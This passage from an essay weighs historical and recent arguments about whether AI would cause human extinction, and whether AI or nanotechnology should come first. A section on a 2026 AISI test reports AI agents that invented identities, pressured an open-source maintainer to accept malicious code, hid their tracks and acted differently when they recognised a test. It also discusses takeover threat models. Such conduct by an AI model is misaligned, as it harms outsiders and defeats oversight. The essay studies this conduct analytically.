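In *Creating Friendly AI*, which came out the following month, Yudkowsky argued that it was a mistake to expect a machine to resent its makers or crave power, since people have those feelings because of how they evolved. He still considered most kinds of unfriendly AI a threat to human survival. He thought extinction would follow if researchers neglected the problem, but he expected the best of them to be able to handle it and did not think they were bound to neglect it.

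Yudkowsky had given up this position by 2006. In a message that June, he wrote that he no longer held the ideas of *Creating Friendly AI* and had moved on to "different approaches and higher standards". He conceded that others could fairly cite the work as an example of what not to do.

He was defending the draft of a chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which appeared in 2008 in a book on global catastrophes. It begins by explaining why people misjudge what an artificial mind would be like. If a biological adaptation needed ten genes, and half the population carried each one, only one individual in 1,024 would have all ten, so natural selection could hardly ever favour the complete set. Complex adaptations can therefore evolve only when nearly everybody already has nearly all the parts. This means that human beings share almost all their complicated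 mental machinery, and they take it for granted because they have never met a mind without it.

An AI need not have any of that machinery. Yudkowsky argued that human minds are a tiny part of a vast range of possible minds, and that most of the goals a mind could have do not include human welfare. Matter and energy would be useful to a superintelligence with almost any of those goals. It would neither love people nor hate them, but they are made of atoms that it could use for something else. This argument supplies the motive missing from Leitl's account, and it applies however the AI came about.

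The argument is weakest in its step from possible goals to likely ones. Most arrangements of a few tonnes of aluminium can't fly, but aeroplanes can, because engineers don't choose arrangements at random. Nobody would choose an AI's goals at random either. Yudkowsky therefore also had to show that people who tried to give an AI good goals would probably fail. His example was a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin.

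In 2001, Hibbard suggested that a machine should learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that engineers should then hard-wire the result as the machine's basic emotions. Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence built this way would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied that such a machine would be far better than any person at recognising happiness and would certainly not be fooled by pictures.

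Yudkowsky answered that the mistake did not depend on the machine being fooled. While the machine was young it could not make molecular faces, so its trainers would never have a chance to tell it that such faces did not count. By the time it could make them, a vast number of tiny smiles would outweigh the trainers' frowns. He wrote that "The AI *is* the code", so the mistaken goal would be the machine's own, and a cleverer machine would not correct it.

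Hibbard had since changed his design so that the machine would keep relearning what happiness was, with living people confirming its judgements. The change matters because continual correction would catch many errors that a single round of training misses, though Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. Correction stops working if the machine becomes able to influence the people who correct it, and the argument for a default loss assumes that it will.

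### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

*The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, published by Ben Goertzel in October 2010, is the best-known early attempt to rebut this reasoning. Goertzel was a friend of the Institute and led OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The Institute had helped fund OpenCog in 2008 and for a time gave him the title of Director of Research. He published the essay after readers of his blog told him that building AGI without a proof of its safety was equivalent to killing everybody.

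The Scary Idea was that progress towards advanced AGI, without a design that was provably safe, was "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". Goertzel complained that he had never seen a clear argument for it and had to construct one himself:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon turn into one with little respect for them.
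3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff", in which it rapidly improves itself far beyond human ability, is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless a hard takeoff starts from a provably Friendly design, it will very probably produce an AI that does not respect people's right to exist.

He agreed that the conclusion made sense if one accepted the premises, but he did not accept them.

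Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection to other beings. LessWrong members debated this at length in *Ben Goertzel: The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010). One argued that any sufficiently intelligent machine would cooperate with people, because wiping them out would forfeit endless opportunities for profitable trade, and another asked how much empathy he had for a bacterium.

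Suppose that in an hour a machine can produce either 1,000 designs or 100 repairs, and a person can produce one of either. The machine is better at both, but it gives up ten designs for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only one. Both gain if the machine trades the person five designs for each repair. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it explains why a rich country trades with a poor one that does everything less well.

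Several members pointed out that the theory assumes the stronger party cannot turn the weaker one into something else. If the land and energy that support one person could run a hundredth of another machine, that fraction would do as many repairs as the person, without pay. Trade protects people only while replacing them costs more than trading with them. A superintelligence might well be able to replace them for less, so the prospect of mutual profit would not reliably keep them safe.

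A brief remark in the same discussion was a stronger objection to the argument. One member wrote that the space of possible minds may contain every combination of intelligence and empathy, but that some of the weirder points deserve much less weight than others. As with the aeroplane objection, the point is that we can learn little from a claim about random minds without an account of how real AI comes to have its goals.

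Goertzel also doubted that human value was fragile. It had changed a great deal through history, already took many forms, and seemed to him fairly robust. Yudkowsky had argued the opposite in a 2009 essay, *Value is Fragile*. He suggested that an AI with every human value except boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it for ever. The history of human values doesn't really answer this, because the people whose values changed could all feel boredom. But it isn't obvious that an AI trained on human behaviour would lose one value completely while keeping all the rest.

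Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, traced the idea of a hard takeoff to a 1965 proposal by the mathematician I. J. Good, which predated the Institute. Goertzel thought such a takeoff possible but could not put odds on it. He considered it very unlikely before somebody had built an AGI plainly as intelligent as a very intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be somewhat gradual. That would give people a warning, but a very fast change could still follow.

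He did not know how a takeoff would end if it began from an AI that seemed friendly but had not been proven so. He thought the answer would depend on features of the AI that researchers could discover only by experimenting with early versions.

He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. A proof would rest on current physics, which might be wrong, and on a precise definition of "safety", which nobody had. He had sketched a design that might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical. These are good reasons to stop waiting for a proof, but they give no reason to think that an unproven AI would be safe. Someone who already believes the Scary Idea could conclude from them that nobody should build AGI at all.

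Goertzel did show how much must be true for the argument to hold. If each of the four claims has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is about 6 per cent. Being 95 per cent confident in the conclusion on the basis of these claims would require almost 99 per cent confidence in each one. AI might also cause a disaster in some other way, so these figures do not give the total risk. Goertzel was more worried about "nasty humans" using early AGI for destruction.

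Goertzel agreed that AGI could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity; the dispute was about how likely that was. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012), Luke Muehlhauser, by then head of the Singularity Institute, began by listing what he and Goertzel agreed on, including that humanity was on a risky course in general. Goertzel wanted to build simple AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers and scientists' helpers, and study their ethics as well as their intelligence. People would then decide together whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone.

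### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares put the claim in its strongest form in their 2025 book, and much of their argument concerns how companies now make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a modern system's output scores well, rather than writing down its goals, and nobody can read those numbers well enough to tell what the system will pursue. Many different drives could produce the same good behaviour during training but very different behaviour in new circumstances. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and it produced humans who like sweetness. Humans later invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides almost no energy.

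In the same way, they expect a superintelligence to end up with preferences best satisfied by something other than flourishing people. It would then use the world's resources to satisfy those preferences, and people could not stop it. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but they could not learn from this one. They can test their methods only on AIs too weak to take over, and the methods must then work the first time on an AI that is strong enough to do so. The book compares the task to launching a space probe that nobody can reach to repair.

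This account is better than the one about random minds because it explains how real training might go wrong. It is also a stronger claim than the premise it supports, which concerns AI built without precautions. Yudkowsky and Soares think the precautions now available would make almost no difference. If they are right, failing to restrict AI developers is the fatal kind of inaction, which is why they want a treaty.

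The philosopher William MacAskill objected in a review that the book conflates two kinds of misalignment. A trained AI's goals may be nearly certain to differ somewhat from what its makers intended, but that doesn't mean they will differ so much that the AI kills everybody. He also thought the comparison with evolution was weak, because evolution had no foresight, while engineers can test a system in situations they choose, look inside it and train it again.

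Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, argued that the case depends on a sudden leap in ability that the book does little to defend. If AI improves gradually, engineers can study many systems that are almost as capable as the dangerous one. Sandberg had made much the same argument to Leitl twenty-four years earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that gradual progress makes no difference, because there must still be a first AI that could win. They are right that there must be a first, but the size of the last step matters a great deal. An engineer who has built ninety-nine bridges, each slightly longer than the one before, has good reason for confidence in the hundredth. Experience with earlier AIs would not justify the same confidence if the next were the first that could gain by deceiving its builders.

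Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, had earlier suggested that an AI might spare people if it cared about them even slightly, because it would have to give up so little to do so. The Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that a man with $170 billion will not hand you $77 just because it is the same tiny fraction of his wealth. The reply shows that the smallness of the sacrifice is not enough by itself, but not that an AI trained on an enormous amount of human writing would lack even the slight concern Christiano had in mind. Without that step, the conclusion that everyone dies is well short of certain.

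### The attack on a real software project

An incident in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, provided some evidence on the old argument between Yudkowsky and Hibbard. AISI was measuring how well AI agents could break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), testers ran seven models a total of 122 times. They deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against malicious hacking.

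In ten of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Nine were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

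The agent deceived people without being told to while trying to complete its task, much as Yudkowsky's imagined superintelligence harms people while pursuing something else. The testers had made this more likely, because in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its scope, and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. But it also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed.

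*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then replayed the scenario in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. In an accompanying post, AISI (2026) reported that telling the model its target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

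Hibbard had assumed that a machine able to recognise what people want would act on it. Mythos 5 could evidently recognise the harm, at least when asked, and often went ahead anyway. This counts against Hibbard's reassurance, but it is weaker support for the claim that trained AIs are indifferent to people, since a system with no concern for its victims would hardly need to persuade itself that they were fictional. But the model might equally have made these excuses because training happened to reward them.

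The high rate of nine runs in 43 comes from conditions AISI chose to draw out everything the models could do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts from the company's own testing and training. Apart from the AISI case, Anthropic already knew of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real systems without permission. The search found those four again, and no others of similar or worse severity. In all four, an evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, then connected it to the internet by mistake. The search relied on Claude to review the suspicious transcripts, and an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four incidents.

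It is still unclear whether the problem is going away in later models. Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. In September, by contrast, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than its predecessors.

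These are the experiments on early systems that Goertzel asked for. They make it hard to argue that an AI will behave well just because it is intelligent and its makers trained it to. Mythos 5 had been through alignment training, and AISI had removed only the filters against hacking.

A few bad runs by one generation of models do not prove that a superintelligence would kill everyone. A maintainer stopped the attack by reading the code, and an agent that breaks rules to finish a task may have no aims beyond the task. To be certain of a loss, we would have to know that no training method anybody is likely to use could produce tolerable goals, and that every failure would be too large to survive. These runs cannot establish that about methods nobody has invented yet.

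Good behaviour cannot establish safety either. Suppose that all 481 million transcripts were a fair sample of future use and contained no catastrophe. By a standard statistical rule, one could then be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below about one in 160 million. With ten billion runs a year, there could still be about sixty catastrophes annually. But the sample would not be fair, because the behaviour of an AI too weak to take over the world cannot show what it would do if it were strong enough. If it also recognises tests, it might have a perfect record only because it knew when people were watching.

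### What AI researchers expect

The newest published figures on extinction itself from a large survey of AI researchers appear to date from October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The organisers put several versions of the question to different groups, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The median answer was a 5 per cent chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", or a similar outcome, though one version produced a median of 10 per cent.

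Only 15 per cent of those invited took part, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism that the survey leaned towards alarmism. AI Impacts replied that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had given the subject little thought gave the same median of 5 per cent. This makes it unlikely that a few campaigners drove the result, but the figure could still be wrong, and AI Impacts itself saw little reason to think such forecasts highly reliable.

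Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to wording. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when respondents answered with a percentage, and about one in 15 million when they answered with "one in X" odds.

Asking researchers a different question can also give a different impression of what they think. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and concludes that for most of them it was not extinction. The two findings are compatible, because a person can put a 5 per cent chance on extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

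The most recent expert forecasts concern a less extreme disaster, in which AI causes more than a tenth of the world's population to die within some five-year period before 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of experts surveyed between May and June 2026 gave this a median chance of 2 per cent if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and 10 per cent if it came to match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

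None of these medians is close to certainty, and Yudkowsky and Soares are far from the typical expert. But respondents gave estimates for the future they expected, including whatever precautions they expected people to take, while the premise concerns AI that arrives without precautions. A researcher who was optimistic about AI overall could answer 5 per cent and still think that AI built without precautions had a 50 per cent chance of causing extinction, if they saw a 10 per cent chance of its being built that way and almost no danger otherwise.

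## The claim that another catastrophe would come first

Even if a carelessly built AI would probably kill everyone, the case for hurrying also required another danger that would arrive however long people delayed building AI. Yudkowsky and Bostrom pointed to molecular nanotechnology. They feared that someone would turn it into a weapon and thought a superintelligence would be the best protection.

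### The forecast of March 1999

In March 1999, Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that without a transhuman intelligence "real soon", "we're dead meat". He gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of survival. He thought a war fought with nanotechnology might come as early as 2003 and expected it before 2015. He considered 2020 the most realistic date for a seed AI to become a superintelligence, although his own planned project, Elisson, might get there by 2006 if all went well. His likeliest dates put the war at least five years before the AI, so the AI would come first only if it arrived early or the war came late. He therefore saw no point in being "picky" about what kind of Singularity he would accept.

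Yudkowsky had explained two months earlier why he thought war so likely. In the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each held back from a nuclear attack because the other could retaliate. He argued that nanotechnological weapons would be more destructive than nuclear ones, that a country could develop them with less visible warning, and that they would give a greater advantage to whoever struck first. He concluded that deterrence would fail, and that a nuclear power that felt threatened by a rival's nanotechnology might launch its missiles before the rival was ready.

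He also thought defence was hopeless. In August, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, estimated how soon other technologies would follow the first working nanotechnology. He expected military goo after three months, spaceships after six months, shields against accidental grey goo after a year, a lunar colony after two years and uploading after four. On this schedule, people would be exposed to military goo for nine months before they had any shield, and he believed no shield would ever stop goo designed for war.

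Billy Brown, another member of the list, doubted that a nuclear war would end civilisation. He thought the existing arsenals could at worst set industry back to its level before the Second World War for a couple of decades, after which the survivors would still reach the Singularity. Yudkowsky replied that the survivors might have worse odds the second time, because he guessed that the resources for nanotechnology would recover faster than the Internet. That is possible, but it is much weaker than the claim that everyone would be dead.

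In April, Yudkowsky gave a more general reason for not waiting. He expected that eventually either the Singularity would happen or somebody would destroy the planet, and wrote that "there are no realistic stable states except those two."

Suppose each year brings a 2 per cent chance of destruction and a 2 per cent chance of the Singularity. The chance that destruction comes first is about a half. If people double the yearly chance of the Singularity, the chance that destruction comes first falls to about a third, which is the case for hurrying. But halving the yearly chance of destruction, without speeding up AI, has the same effect. Yudkowsky's preference for speeding up AI therefore depended on his belief that neither deterrence nor shields could make nanotechnology much safer. It also depended on counting any Singularity as a success.

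### A timetable for overtaking nanotechnology

*The Plan to Singularity* turned this forecast into a schedule. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology," Yudkowsky wrote, and he set 2010 as the deadline for finishing a seed AI, with 2005 preferable. He warned that nobody could count on finishing by 2005 or on having until 2020.

In an appendix, Yudkowsky explains how he arrived at the dates. They were part of what he called *navigation*, his method of choosing actions by how far they shifted the odds. For each technology, he estimated when it would arrive if work continued at its current pace and none of the other technologies arrived first to speed it up. He had already given the list a set of these dates in July 1999. By the time he wrote the plan, he had moved the date for nanotechnology earlier because of reported breakthroughs and large new investments.

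| Technology | Expected in July 1999 | Expected in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2015 | Even odds by 2010, perhaps earlier |
| AI more intelligent than people | 2020 | 2020 |
| First uploads | 2040 | 2040 |
| Uploading for the average person | 2060 | 2060 |

At the then-current pace, AI would arrive about ten years after nanotechnology. But Yudkowsky thought AI was unusually easy to speed up because, as he told the list in September 1999, developing it took little more than a desktop computer, a compiler and a talented programmer. Uploading was thirty years behind and would need a huge laboratory, so he concluded that only AI could arrive before nanotechnology.

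The evidence for the dates was thin. The nanotechnology date started from Drexler's prediction of 2015, which *Wired* had quoted in 1995. When somebody asked about the AI date, Yudkowsky said it was how long other researchers would need "to think their way out of a cardboard box" without him in charge. He based the uploading date on a paper by the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, but when a list member who posted as den Otter checked the paper, he could not find the date in it. Yudkowsky looked again and conceded that the paper described how to obtain a wiring diagram of a brain, which he did not think would be enough to preserve a mind. He still seemed to remember reading 2040 somewhere.

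Yudkowsky wrote that he never did the arithmetic of navigation exactly, because estimates within a factor of ten usually gave clear advice. He added that navigation was the wrong tool if small changes in the assumptions changed the advice. Here they could, because if nanotechnology arrived in 2025 rather than 2010, AI would arrive first at its current pace and nobody would need to hurry. Yudkowsky had considered this very unlikely, since he had earlier put the chance of nanotechnology arriving between 2002 and 2020 at 95 per cent. The timetable therefore depended on his confidence in a date that he had just moved by several years.

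The plan also covered the possibility that nanotechnology would come first. Besides putting survivors in space, Yudkowsky wanted to have a "brute-force" seed AI designed and ready. Nanotechnology would soon provide enormously powerful computers, which the AI would use to make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through far more possibilities. He compared it to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining vastly more moves than he could. With the design already finished, the dangerous period would last little longer than the time between the first nanotechnology and the first of these computers.

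If that failed, he suggested attaching tiny devices to a volunteer's neurons in the hope of making the volunteer intelligent enough to write the AI. He recognised that machines safe enough to work inside a living brain would be much harder to make than weapons, and would probably come later.

The brute-force AI shows how little weight he gave to safety at this stage. Its designers would rely on raw computing power because they did not know how to build intelligence more efficiently, and they would start it during an emergency. Within two years, he was arguing that such abundant computing power made AI more dangerous.

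### The order of two dangers

By 2001 Yudkowsky thought a badly designed AI could itself wipe out humanity, so he needed a better reason for wanting AI before nanotechnology. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he maintained that AI was intrinsically safer than nanotechnology, but called this "logically beside the point". He argued that AI should come first because success with it would reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than success with nanotechnology would reduce the danger from AI.

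Suppose a patient with a weak heart needs both a heart operation and a new hip. The heart operation carries a 10 per cent risk of death. The hip operation carries an 8 per cent risk while the heart is weak, but only 1 per cent once surgeons have repaired it. The patient has about an 89 per cent chance of surviving both operations if the heart operation comes first, and about an 83 per cent chance if the hip operation does. The heart operation should therefore come first, even though it is more dangerous.

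Yudkowsky thought AI was like the heart operation because a Friendly superintelligence might remove the other danger completely. He imagined a "Sysop" that would govern physical matter much as an operating system governs a computer. It would let people do whatever they liked with their own property, but would stop them from, for example, turning it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house. Friendly AIs of roughly human ability could also help by working eagerly on defences against nanotechnology and refusing to work on weapons.

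Their refusal would not achieve much by itself. In a footnote, Yudkowsky imagined such an AI declining an objectionable job and telling its employer to "go buy a tool-level AI". An army could do the same, so most of the protection would have to come from a superintelligence powerful enough to stop other people from building the weapons.

Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in 2002 from a general policy he called *differential technological development*. He thought that a ban on a profitable technology would probably fail, but that people could influence the order in which technologies arrived by slowing down the dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. Yudkowsky favoured only speeding up the protective ones. When den Otter asked Yudkowsky why he did nothing to hinder nanotechnology if he thought it would blow up the world, he replied that he could stop only the developers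 who listened to him, and that they were probably the best people to have it.

Superintelligence was one of the technologies Bostrom wanted to speed up. He acknowledged its dangers but thought people would have to face them "at some point no matter what". Getting it early would help with other dangers. It could advise governments and make nanotechnology advance so quickly that defences would follow soon after the first dangerous machines. If human engineers needed ten years to develop those defences and a superintelligence needed one, people would spend nine fewer years exposed to an attack they could not stop.

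In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom argued that humanity might avoid the danger from nanotechnology altogether if superintelligence came first, but that in the reverse order it would have to survive nanotechnology and then face superintelligence as well. He concluded that the safest course was to develop superintelligence as soon as possible, but with great care.

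His earlier paper allowed for one main exception. If uploads were a safer route to superintelligence than AI, it might be better for nanotechnology to come first, because it would make uploading much easier. Success with nanotechnology would then greatly reduce the danger from AI, and Yudkowsky's comparison might be reversed.

### Why cheaper computers might make AI more dangerous

Yudkowsky had a second argument against delay, which would apply even if nanotechnology turned out to be harmless. In March 2001 a single chip could do about a billion operations a second, and chip speeds were doubling every couple of years. He thought the total power of the world's networked computers was doubling faster, perhaps every nine months. At these rates, a ten-year delay would make a chip about 32 times as fast and the network about ten thousand times as powerful.

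Yudkowsky expected this growth to let ever smaller groups create AI, since a programmer with a faster computer can succeed with a less ingenious design. He pictured the intelligence needed to create AI as a line that began far above human ability and slowly descended toward a row of peaks. Each peak represented an AI project, and its height represented the ability of the researchers. When the line touched the tallest peak, that project would succeed.

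Making an AI Friendly required an understanding of minds and goals, and he saw no obvious reason why faster computers would provide it. If AI were built when it had only just become possible, its builders would be exceptionally able people, with a good chance of understanding Friendliness too. If it arrived only after another decade of faster computers, much less able people could build it, and they might not understand the danger. He concluded that the best time to create a Friendly AI was shortly after AI first became possible.

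Cheaper computing would also make it harder for careful developers to keep up. Yudkowsky predicted that Friendliness would take at most a tenth as many programming hours as the rest of the AI, so a project that included it would not fall far behind one that did not. But with enough computing power, developers could breed an AI by directed evolution with very little programming. Friendliness would then take up most of their time, and a team that skipped it would finish well ahead. He thought humanity might survive this if there were ten leading projects, "but not a hundred".

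Yudkowsky's reasoning is a good case for starting safety work early but a weaker one for building AI early, because Friendliness could become easier with time even if more computing power does not help. Researchers who spend ten years on the problem can write down what they learn, so the next group does not have to rediscover it. Most bridge engineers could not have invented the theory they use to calculate loads. Yudkowsky partly recognised this, since he thought that if money came to matter more than talent, safety would depend on how widely AI researchers knew and accepted a workable theory.

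Money now matters a great deal, as the size of today's data centres shows. More computing power has also helped safety research in a way he did not allow for. When AISI replayed its hacking incident in simulation, its researchers could study the reasoning a capable model produced to justify an attack, which would have been impossible with the programs of 2001.

The arguments from computing power and from nanotechnology also support opposite policies on computers. If faster chips make careless AI easier, slowing them down would give safety researchers more time. But slower chips would delay the Friendly AI that was supposed to arrive before nanotechnology. Yudkowsky was more worried about nanotechnology, so he opposed slowing computers down relative to other technologies.

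### What hurrying would have to achieve

Hurrying can help only if the other catastrophe would strike after the hurried AI was ready and before the careful one was. Suppose one project could finish a superintelligence in 2010 by rushing, and another could finish in 2030 by taking its time. Neither would be ready to prevent a nanowar in 2008, and either could prevent one in 2040. The rushed project has an advantage only if the war would otherwise break out between 2010 and 2030.

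Yudkowsky therefore had to show that nanowar would probably happen soon, not just eventually, and nobody had built an assembler by 2015. Bostrom gave no date in his case for early superintelligence, but he faced the same difficulty. He did not say how much of the danger from nanotechnology fell in the years that could be saved by building superintelligence sooner.

Den Otter pointed out in July 1999 that Yudkowsky's own dates made his plan look doubtful. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology in 2015 and AI in 2020, and five years was ample time to wipe out civilisation if nanotechnology was as dangerous as he believed. Bringing AI forward to 2017 would make little difference if the weapons were ready three months after nanotechnology arrived. For the plan to work, AI had to arrive before nanotechnology. Bostrom's version of the argument doesn't require this, because if the danger is spread over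 many years, each year saved removes some of it.

Den Otter also disagreed with Yudkowsky about which danger was worse, because he thought superintelligence was more dangerous than nanotechnology. In his view, nanotechnology left some room for error, since people could run away from nanotechnological weapons, hide from them and perhaps even fight them. A hostile superintelligence would find new ways to defeat every defence. He wanted to use nanotechnology to escape into space and work on uploading there, so that he could become superintelligent himself.

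Yudkowsky had already dismissed a similar plan to settle Mars, giving it a probability of "effectively zero". He saw little difference between the two weapons if both could kill everyone, and he argued that a superintelligence might be kind, whereas goo certainly would not be. The last point is fair, but in the plan he allowed that some people might survive a nanowar, whereas a hostile superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

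The two technologies might not arrive separately. Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to create nanotechnology itself, by the fastest route it could find. In August 1999, he imagined a seed AI getting access over the Internet to a laboratory at Zyvex, an American company that hoped to build an assembler, and finishing "before anyone has time to panic". Building AI first would therefore still bring nanotechnology, but under the AI's control, which is reassuring only if the AI is Friendly.

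Less capable AI might even bring nanowar closer. Yudkowsky had praised Mark Gubrud's paper *Nanotechnology and International Security* as the only "halfway sane analysis" he had seen of the military danger. But the dangerous arms race Gubrud described involved factories "fully automated by advanced artificial intelligence", according to a passage in the archives of the Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes nanotechnology. If nanowar requires advanced AI, faster progress in AI may help to cause it.

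Yudkowsky answered that a self-improving AI would jump so sharply from less than human to far more than human intelligence that the stages between would be too brief to be a problem. But he wondered whether he was being as naive about the military uses of AI as he thought Zyvex was about those of nanotechnology, and whether any technology capable of saving the world would be able to destroy it two years earlier.

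Hurrying also leaves less time for safety work. In 1999 Yudkowsky did not think this mattered much, because he doubted that careful design would change how a superintelligence behaved. In October, a list member named Xiaoguang Li summarised his argument and then objected that a "Power", the list's word for a superintelligence, would almost certainly regard people as insignificant. Yudkowsky accepted the summary and put the chance of a good outcome between 10 and 60 per cent. But he thought that if benevolent Powers were possible, it would be because nothing stood in their way, not because people had made a heroic effort. On that view, ten more years of preparation would achieve nothing and would leave ten more years in which nanotechnology could kill everyone. In March he had told den Otter to create an AI as fast as possible, almost regardless of the odds that it would be hostile.

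Once he decided that good design could make the difference between survival and extinction, he had a reason to take time to prepare. A similar reason to wait can change the order of the patient's operations. Suppose surgeons are about to introduce a technique that cuts the risk of the heart operation from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. The patient can then have the hip operation now, at a risk of 8 per cent, and wait for the new technique. The chance of surviving both is about 90 per cent, slightly better than the 89 per cent from having the heart operation immediately. The heart operation still does more to make the other one safe, but that is no longer enough reason to have it first.

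In 2001 Yudkowsky could recommend building AI quickly because he expected Friendliness to take little of the programmers' time. He later came to believe it might take decades of research. If it does, going ahead without Friendliness is justified only if nanotechnology would be extremely dangerous during those decades.

### Leitl's opposite order

Eugene Leitl used much the same reasoning in September 2000 to argue for delaying AI. Like Yudkowsky, he thought relinquishment would not last. But Leitl suggested that speeding up some technologies and holding back others "might save our ass in the end", and he stressed the word "might". He wanted uploads to come first and did not want anyone to breed AI by artificial evolution until they were ready to deal with it.

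The uploads would have to be what Leitl called mature, meaning that they had changed themselves extensively so that they ran between a thousand and a million times faster than a living person and used far less computing power than the original emulation. At the top of that range, an upload would experience a year in about half a minute. An immature upload, newly copied from a person's brain, would still be very human. A population of mature uploads could compete with evolved AIs, which ordinary people could not do.

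Ordinary people would then depend on the uploads' "posthuman kindness" to protect them from AI and not to kill them. Leitl proposed slowing the transition until as many people as possible had become uploads. If the Amish refused, he would have uploaded them by force and hidden it from them, which he admitted was "ethically iffy".

Leitl was no more confident than Yudkowsky that his preferred technology would arrive first. He thought a large project, if it started immediately, could produce realistic computer models of individual nematode worms in ten to fifteen years, or between 2010 and 2015. Researchers would then move on to fruit flies, mice and eventually people. But the day before making his proposal, he had predicted that computers would be powerful enough to breed an AI from scratch in twenty to thirty years. That would leave between five and twenty years to get from a worm with 302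 neurons to a human brain with tens of billions, and then to produce a mature upload, so AI would probably arrive first unless people held it back for a long time.

Yudkowsky thought nobody could hold it back for long enough. By his dates, waiting for uploads meant preventing nanowar from 2015 to 2040 and stopping everyone from building AI from 2020 to 2040. He also argued that technology would be able to destroy the planet or build an AI at least five years before it could upload anybody. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants uploads first, but den Otter had found the same problem in Yudkowsky's plan, since each of them was relying on a technology that he expected to arrive after the danger.

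Leitl and Yudkowsky chose opposite orders mainly because they feared different things. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnological weapons to cause a catastrophe first and hoped that an AI would stop them. Leitl was more afraid of evolved AI and hoped that uploads would stop it. People can therefore agree that a catastrophe is coming and that no ban will hold, but still disagree about whether to speed AI up or slow it down.

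Leitl's order would also be worth the wait only if uploads treated people better than AI would. Yudkowsky doubted that it mattered whether a superintelligence had started out as "a baby human or a baby AI". In a message that another list member quoted the same week, Leitl himself doubted that an outsider would notice much difference between a group of uploads and the AIs they were competing with. He hoped one or two uploads might still be human enough and nice enough to help the bystanders.

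## The reply that no comparable catastrophe was near

The case for building AI quickly is much weaker if no other catastrophe is likely to come first, because people could then take as long as they needed to make AI safe. This is a reason to delay building AI, and even someone who is terrified of AI can accept it. Sceptics have also made a different reply, that AI is too far off to need preparing for, which is a reason to delay safety research. Someone who thinks AI is a century away can accept that reply and still expect a nanotechnological war next year.

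### The doubters of 1998 to 2001

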